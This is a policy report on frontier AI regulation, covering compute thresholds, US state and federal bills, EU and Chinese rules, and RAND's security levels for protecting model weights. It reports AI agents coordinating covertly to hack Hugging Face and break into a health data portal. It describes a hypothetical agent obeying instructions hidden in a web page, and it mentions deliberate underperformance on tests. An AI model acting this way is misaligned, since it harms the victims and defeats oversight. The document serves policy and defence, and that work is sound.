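# Policy priorities for frontier AI: security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial robustness and confidentiality of model weights

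## Frontier models, their weights and the five areas of policy

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One model can write software, summarise case law and tutor a student in chemistry. It can also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States, build these models. Attackers can also use the models' capabilities, and governments have begun to set rules for the companies. Existing and proposed rules fall into five areas: confidentiality of model weights, security of developers' systems, monitoring, adversarial robustness and preparedness.

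The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists several events of 2026 that suggest how capable AI systems have become at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May it had limited the release. Hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent broke into the data portal of Australia's public health system.

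### From training run to product

Training begins with a very large collection of text and a network whose parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the correct token slightly more likely. This process repeats for trillions of tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes the later stages of training in some detail. DeepSeek pre-trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then made separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then from rewards for its own attempts (reinforcement learning). Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, a form of distillation (training one model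 on another's outputs). Developers rarely share this much. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared details of its methods.

Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At four bits each, the format DeepSeek uses for most of them, they take up about 0.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without paying for its training.

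Most leading American developers keep their weights on servers in data centres. Users send text to the server and receive only the model's reply, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. With an open-weight model such as V4-Pro, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

A developer can also use a model inside the company before releasing it to customers. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only when it lets someone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving it to an outside tester does not count. A model that the whole engineering staff relies on may therefore not count as deployed under the law, even though a thief could already steal its weights and the model may already have access to company systems. California partly closes this gap by requiring large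 developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. In AGORA's text it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

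- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public in much the same form does not count. A biased hiring tool falls outside the definition no matter how many people it treats unfairly. The federal bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition and adds cyber weapons to the list.

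### Why laws count computation

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier AI has to decide whom the rules cover, and the usual method is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For frontier models the quantity is mostly training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose above 10²³. California and the federal bill both use 10²⁶ and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

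Erben and colleagues give several reasons for using training computation as the measure. More computation has reliably produced better models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and cloud companies could check it without seeing trade secrets. Models that use more computation also cost more to train, so the rules fall on firms that can afford to comply. The alternatives are worse in at least one of these respects. Benchmark scores exist only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Nobody agrees on which salaries and failed experiments to include in a training cost.

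The estimate itself takes one line:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Computing a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more. Together that makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

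6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

Such a model is just above the common 10²⁶ threshold. The formula leaves out a small part of the computation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ that Erben and colleagues cite.

A regulator can also estimate this figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the example above in about five weeks. A large gap between a developer's two estimates needs explaining.

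### What the count misses

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is an awkward case for all these laws. Only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. That is about a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one, which the later training stages could well push it over. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly fifty times as many. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro only three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, measured a lag of about eight months. On CAISI's figure, then, frontier abilities appear in less than a year in a model that anyone can download and that a 10²⁶ threshold does not cover.

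Part of the explanation is that developers get more from each operation than they used to, and part is that a model's ability now depends heavily on how much computation it uses when it runs. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that measured performance depends on both the amount of this computation and how the tester allocates it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none of them imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when it runs. DeepSeek's own figures support a smaller reduction. Its smaller V4-Flash took about a quarter of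 V4-Pro's pre-training computation. Given a larger budget for thinking, it reaches comparable results on reasoning, but it still trails on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

Distillation is a further gap. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition, matching a model with 235 billion parameters that took "nearly 60,000 times more training compute". That ratio appears to count only the distillation step, not the pre-training of the small model or its teacher. The small model's score is striking, but it does not show that a laboratory could build such a model from scratch with one sixty-thousandth of the compute.

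A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training computation at the frontier has doubled about every six months. Epoch AI had counted 33 public models above 10²⁵ operations by about mid-2025, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU move to 10²⁶. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but the federal bill would only let officials raise its threshold.

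No one outside the company really knows how much computation was used to train a model. The regulations in force rely on developers' own reports. For closed models, Epoch AI often has to estimate training computation from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, and it gives no estimate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

Erben and colleagues would still use the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models. They would leave smaller but dangerous models to a separate power in the EU Act, which lets the Commission designate a model for its capabilities. Ansari would also keep the threshold as a first screen. California's definition of a frontier model includes no similar power, although the legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require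 another law. Executive Order 14409 uses ability instead of a threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it directs federal agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified test of hacking skill. Developers cannot see what the test contains, so they cannot plan around it as they can around a numerical threshold.

### Five ways to fail

Each of the five areas answers a different failure.

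| Area | The failure | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of model weights | Someone copies the weights | Few people with access, encryption, limits on outgoing data |
| Security of developers' systems | Intruders get into the company's systems, or a model gets out of them | Isolated test environments, narrow permissions for agents |
| Monitoring | Government does not know what is happening | Incident reports, official tests, audits |
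| Adversarial robustness | Users or attackers defeat the safeguards | Training to refuse, filters, attack exercises before release |
| Preparedness | Harm occurs and nobody has a plan | Drills, named contacts, legal power to halt a model |

Keeping model weights confidential overlaps with securing systems, but the two are different problems. An employee with authorized access can steal the weights, and an intruder can tamper with a model without copying its weights.

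A hypothetical case shows how one failure can lead to another. A developer finishes a model with exceptional hacking skills and, months before release, sets it to work on the company's own code. The model's safeguards fail when one of its agents opens a web page and follows instructions that attackers have hidden there. Security fails too, because the agent has wider permissions than its task needs and nothing blocks its connection to the outside. Over several nights, the attackers steal the weights. The company sees odd traffic but cannot agree on what it means and tells no one, and no official knows that the model exists. The attackers retrain the model to stop refusing requests and rent it out. A month later, ransomware shuts down a chain of hospitals, and the health department has no contact at the developer and no procedure for such an attack.

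Strength in one area would have helped little without the others. The developer's filters and account bans work only on its own servers, so they don't apply to stolen weights. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models at the time of use, judged none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and found that retraining removes the safeguards built into the model. An emergency order to switch a model off helps only if officials know where the copies are, which they can learn only through monitoring. A prompt report would have given the hospitals a month to patch their systems, but only if someone had been responsible for warning them.

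### Release cycles and legislative time

Developers now release leading models within weeks of one another. According to Erben and colleagues, training one takes two to six months, and a model can fall behind almost immediately. DeepSeek, for example, reported that V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests but fell short of GPT-5.4.

Legislation moves more slowly than frontier AI. California acted quickly on SB 53, which was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September. But the state's first official advice on whether the definition of a frontier model still fits is not due until 1 January 2027, and it will be nonbinding. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. If Congress passed the U.S. House of Representatives bill now, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, developers would have at least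 a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the threshold would have to be reviewed only once every two years. If training computation keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold between reviews.

Secure facilities and trained staff take as long to put in place as laws. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developing even the option to secure some weights against hostile states could take years, because the models must stay in heavy use by people the developer has no reason to trust. Trained assessors are also scarce. One proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have defence research centres test models for the government. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, but the proposal still budgets $30 million to $75 million for the first year. A government that waits for a law before it starts hiring and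 building will add these delays to the time the law takes. CSET advises starting with what agencies can do under existing powers, such as passing threat intelligence to developers and drawing up emergency plans.

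## Laws in force and bills before legislatures

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The binding rules in the United States come from California, New York and Illinois, whose laws closely resemble one another. The European Union regulates more models and a wider range of harms.

| Law | Who has duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
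| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed December 2025, takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted mid-2026, audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

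### One template in three states

Under the state laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Large developers, which in California means those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and deciding which safeguards to apply.

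According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois require large developers to file ownership and business information with the state. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits.

Legislators settled on this template after a more demanding one failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The next year its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to *The new frontier*, an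 article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed both closely, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that OpenAI saw the bill as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the country.

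CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills with the EU's code and with voluntary commitments, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The similarity to industry practice helps explain why these laws passed, but it also means that they require little of companies that already follow good practice, and they may not achieve much more with companies that don't. Bullock (2026) gives xAI as an example in *Congress Should Do Something*. The company complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce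 Department could.

Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that failed in the state senate in 2026 after a letter from the White House. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American developers. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm, as CSIS notes, in addition to the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses covered by the American laws. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary,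 but a company that does not sign must show the Commission some other way that it complies. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for a written framework, risk assessments and mitigations, much as SB 53 does, so a developer can probably reuse much of its paperwork.

Britain has no frontier AI statute. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a domestic AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement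 on AI regulation* (2026). Without such a law, British officials need developers' consent to test their models.

China regulates AI mainly at the point where a service reaches the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, regardless of how much computation was used in training. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

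### Federal action without a statute

The Trump administration first tried to limit state regulation of AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that such models might be released only "after they've been proven safe".

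Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up only a voluntary framework. Under it, the National Security Agency leads a programme that tests models for offensive hacking ability. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release.

On 12 June the government went much further, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock writes that in practice this meant Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock takes no firm position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised with powers Congress had written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Bullock concludes that Congress needs to legislate.

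In late September, Trump and AI executives signed an accord. Like the June order, it is not an act of Congress, and a later president could abandon either.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal started out much larger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and covered schools, layoffs and research funding as well as frontier safety. It would have made CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a regulator with $100 million a year, and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing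 the ban on state regulation, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the rules on frontier safety and leaves out most of the rest, including the new charter for CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system instead. The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. In September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later, so the July bill was then the latest complete version.

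The July bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, pass a yearly compliance audit, register with the Commerce Department |
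| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework is good enough. King compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it is finished, and the IVO's work to judging the essay's arguments.

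Kestrel, an invented developer, has trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past 36 months, Kestrel and its affiliates have earned $4.3 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. Its spending is high enough for the top tier, but its revenue is not, so Kestrel is a large developer and needs no IVO. The 36-month window moves forward at the start of every month. If each move drops a month with $20 million of revenue and adds one with $220 million, the total grows by $200 million a month. After four months it reaches $5.1 billion, and Kestrel becomes a very large developer. It then has 90 days to hire an IVO, or longer if the first IVOs have only recently received their licences.

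A laboratory that has spent $20 billion but has no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, because both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. King calls this a loophole and would let either spending or revenue qualify a developer as very large. On this point the bill still improves on the June draft, which exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from all its frontier duties. It requires even a laboratory without revenue to report on its models and incidents.

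Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who opts in to the system, could sue. A violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. For a company with annual sales of $30 billion, that is about 1.2% of sales, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3%, or $900 million. The American penalty is therefore severe for a company like Kestrel but milder, relative to sales, for the biggest developers. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, and defying an emergency order to halt a model could cost up to $10 million a day.

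### Other proposals in Congress

Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the lower tiers of the FRONTIER Act mainly require developers to explain what they do about that risk. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the government might also gain power to block the release of unsafe models, and that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon.

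The Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks were between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. The American AI Security Act, which also dates from September, has not become law either.

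On the day Trahan published her revisions, Representatives Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a limited emergency power. Much of this overlaps with the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling", would let states adopt stronger rules of their own.

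### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, divides people who otherwise want much the same rules. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard. Obernolte's office warns of a "patchwork" of state regulations in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to King, with such a patchwork developers would have to file the same reports many times, and if two states made contradictory demands, a company might need separate products or have to leave one of the states.

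Opponents reply that Congress would be replacing existing state laws with a promise. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Some conservatives also object, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

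The patchwork argument is weaker today than it may become. Complying with three nearly identical laws takes little extra work, and a company can follow the strictest of them everywhere, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts many developers will do. The burden would grow if a dozen states adopted conflicting definitions. The opponents' argument depends on how well the Commerce Department would carry out its role. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the staff and expertise to license auditors and write detailed standards, but notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Federal expertise is a reason to have a federal law, but it doesn't by itself justify forbidding states from adding to one.

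The number of state laws a preemption clause would override also matters, and proposals have become narrower. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft covered only laws "specifically regulating" model development, but Bullock pointed out that no earlier preemption statute used that phrase and that courts would probably read it to cover more than the three frontier laws. Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law requiring developers to disclose summaries of their training data. Bullock judged the draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. After the July bill narrowed the clause, King reports, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

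The July clause covers three subjects: developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how they handle it, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably survive, since it does not concern catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too. They matter because the federal bill gives employees no route for reporting violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

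In other ways the July clause goes further than the draft, or leaves room for dispute:

- It has no expiry date, whereas the draft's preemption would have ended after three years.
- It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations". King takes this to mean new state laws. The sponsors' own explanation, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. If the word "new" stays in the bill, a court may have to decide whether existing laws survive.
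- On incident reporting it covers any AI model, but the federal duty to report falls only on frontier developers. On a plain reading, a state could not require the maker of a capable model below 10²⁶ operations to report a theft of its weights, and federal law would not require it either.

### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Its top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wants the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. Democratic chairs will also decide which bills get hearings and votes, which improves the prospects of federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

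Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had accepted "guardrails" that would not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Trump might therefore sign a modest bill, but his administration has sought preemption of state laws since 2025 and can insist on it. In the old Congress, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption in return for federal safety rules. Democrats will have more bargaining power after January, but they will probably still have to make that trade. If they refuse, or if the talks fail again, New York's law will take effect in 2027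 and Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 without any overriding federal law.

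## How model weights are stolen and how they can be protected

The state laws require developers to report some thefts of model weights, but reporting a theft does not undo it. The thief's copy works as well as the original, and the thief can copy it again at almost no cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites one or possibly two earlier leaks of leading models that nobody could reverse: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

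A stolen model is cheap to use. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the network is laid out), which the weights may reveal. The stolen file does not include the developer's filters, and retraining can remove the model's refusals. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) called this loss of safeguards much worse than the loss of intellectual property.

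### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, then published an interim report in 2023 and the full framework in 2024. The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems.

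| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
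| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with a machine-learning library |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or training a spy to apply for a job |

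A strong defence against one group of attacks does nothing against the others. A company can encrypt its main store of weights perfectly and still have them stolen from a copy that a researcher left on a test server. Many successful attacks are ordinary. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years.

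Recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume, according to RAND, because recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. A recruiter might approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and claim to want to slow it down. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee for it. The experts disagreed about many of the attack vectors but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

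### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. The definitions below are from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that reprints them. The figures are rough upper limits for each class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
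|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year | $10 million | Intelligence agencies on standard operations |
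| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states on their top priorities |

Disgruntled employees have far less money than a crime syndicate, but defending against either takes a similar investment because the employees already have access. The same state can appear in both of the top two classes, OC4 and OC5. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

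The experts' estimates varied much more for states than for the three weaker classes of attacker. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A risk estimate based on publicly known breaches will therefore be too low.

### Five security levels

RAND's security levels (SL) run from 1 to 5. Each is meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

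SL1 is ordinary office security, which keeps out amateurs but few other attackers. The developer encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires two-factor authentication at login and installs software updates within about two weeks. The security team can be a single person.

At SL2 the developer applies good industry practice across the company. The weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. Staff log in with physical security keys, an outside firm tests the defenses by trying to break in, and the security team tests staff with fake phishing emails. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers, but it does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

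SL3 is meant to protect against insiders and organised crime. Even authorised staff can no longer open the weights file directly, and any change to sensitive code needs two people's approval. Employees with access go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team tests the system by attacking it with a real employee's credentials. The developer maintains two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. The security team has at least two dozen people.

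SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. Because these agencies know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, the developer relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. The weights sit on dedicated machines in a separate room, and nobody may bring a phone near them. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows to about 100 people, the number of independent security layers rises to four, and the company vets its investors.

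SL5 is meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside specialised sealed devices, behind eight independent layers of security, with protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. The developer also provides personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

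Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft all invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, which supports the more pessimistic view. But a defence can be worth having even if a top state could eventually beat it. If SL4 stops routine operations, a state that wants the weights has to make them one of its few top priorities and divert effort from another target. It may also need years, and by then the model may be out of date.

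### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights is another target, and an attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who has access. Under SL3, developers therefore keep the weights in a few central stores and bar researchers from making their own copies. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them over a connection that limits what comes out. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

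Better software eases this dilemma, because most work on a model does not require the weights file. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher needs to send in data, see the results and send back corrections, all of which a narrow interface can allow. Some work needs more access. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a network) give full access to the weights and so fail SL3. A developer would have to rebuild these tools or move the work to an isolated network, which would slow some safety research as well as other work.

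### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are small and its weights are very large, so a developer can make theft slow by limiting how much data leaves the building. Take a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying the same terabyte takes:

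1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days

In the first case an attacker could finish copying the weights overnight, but in the second the security team would have more than three months to notice. SL4 requires a hardware limit, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because an attacker who controls the software could remove a limit set there. A hardware limit slows the copying even if nobody detects the attack.

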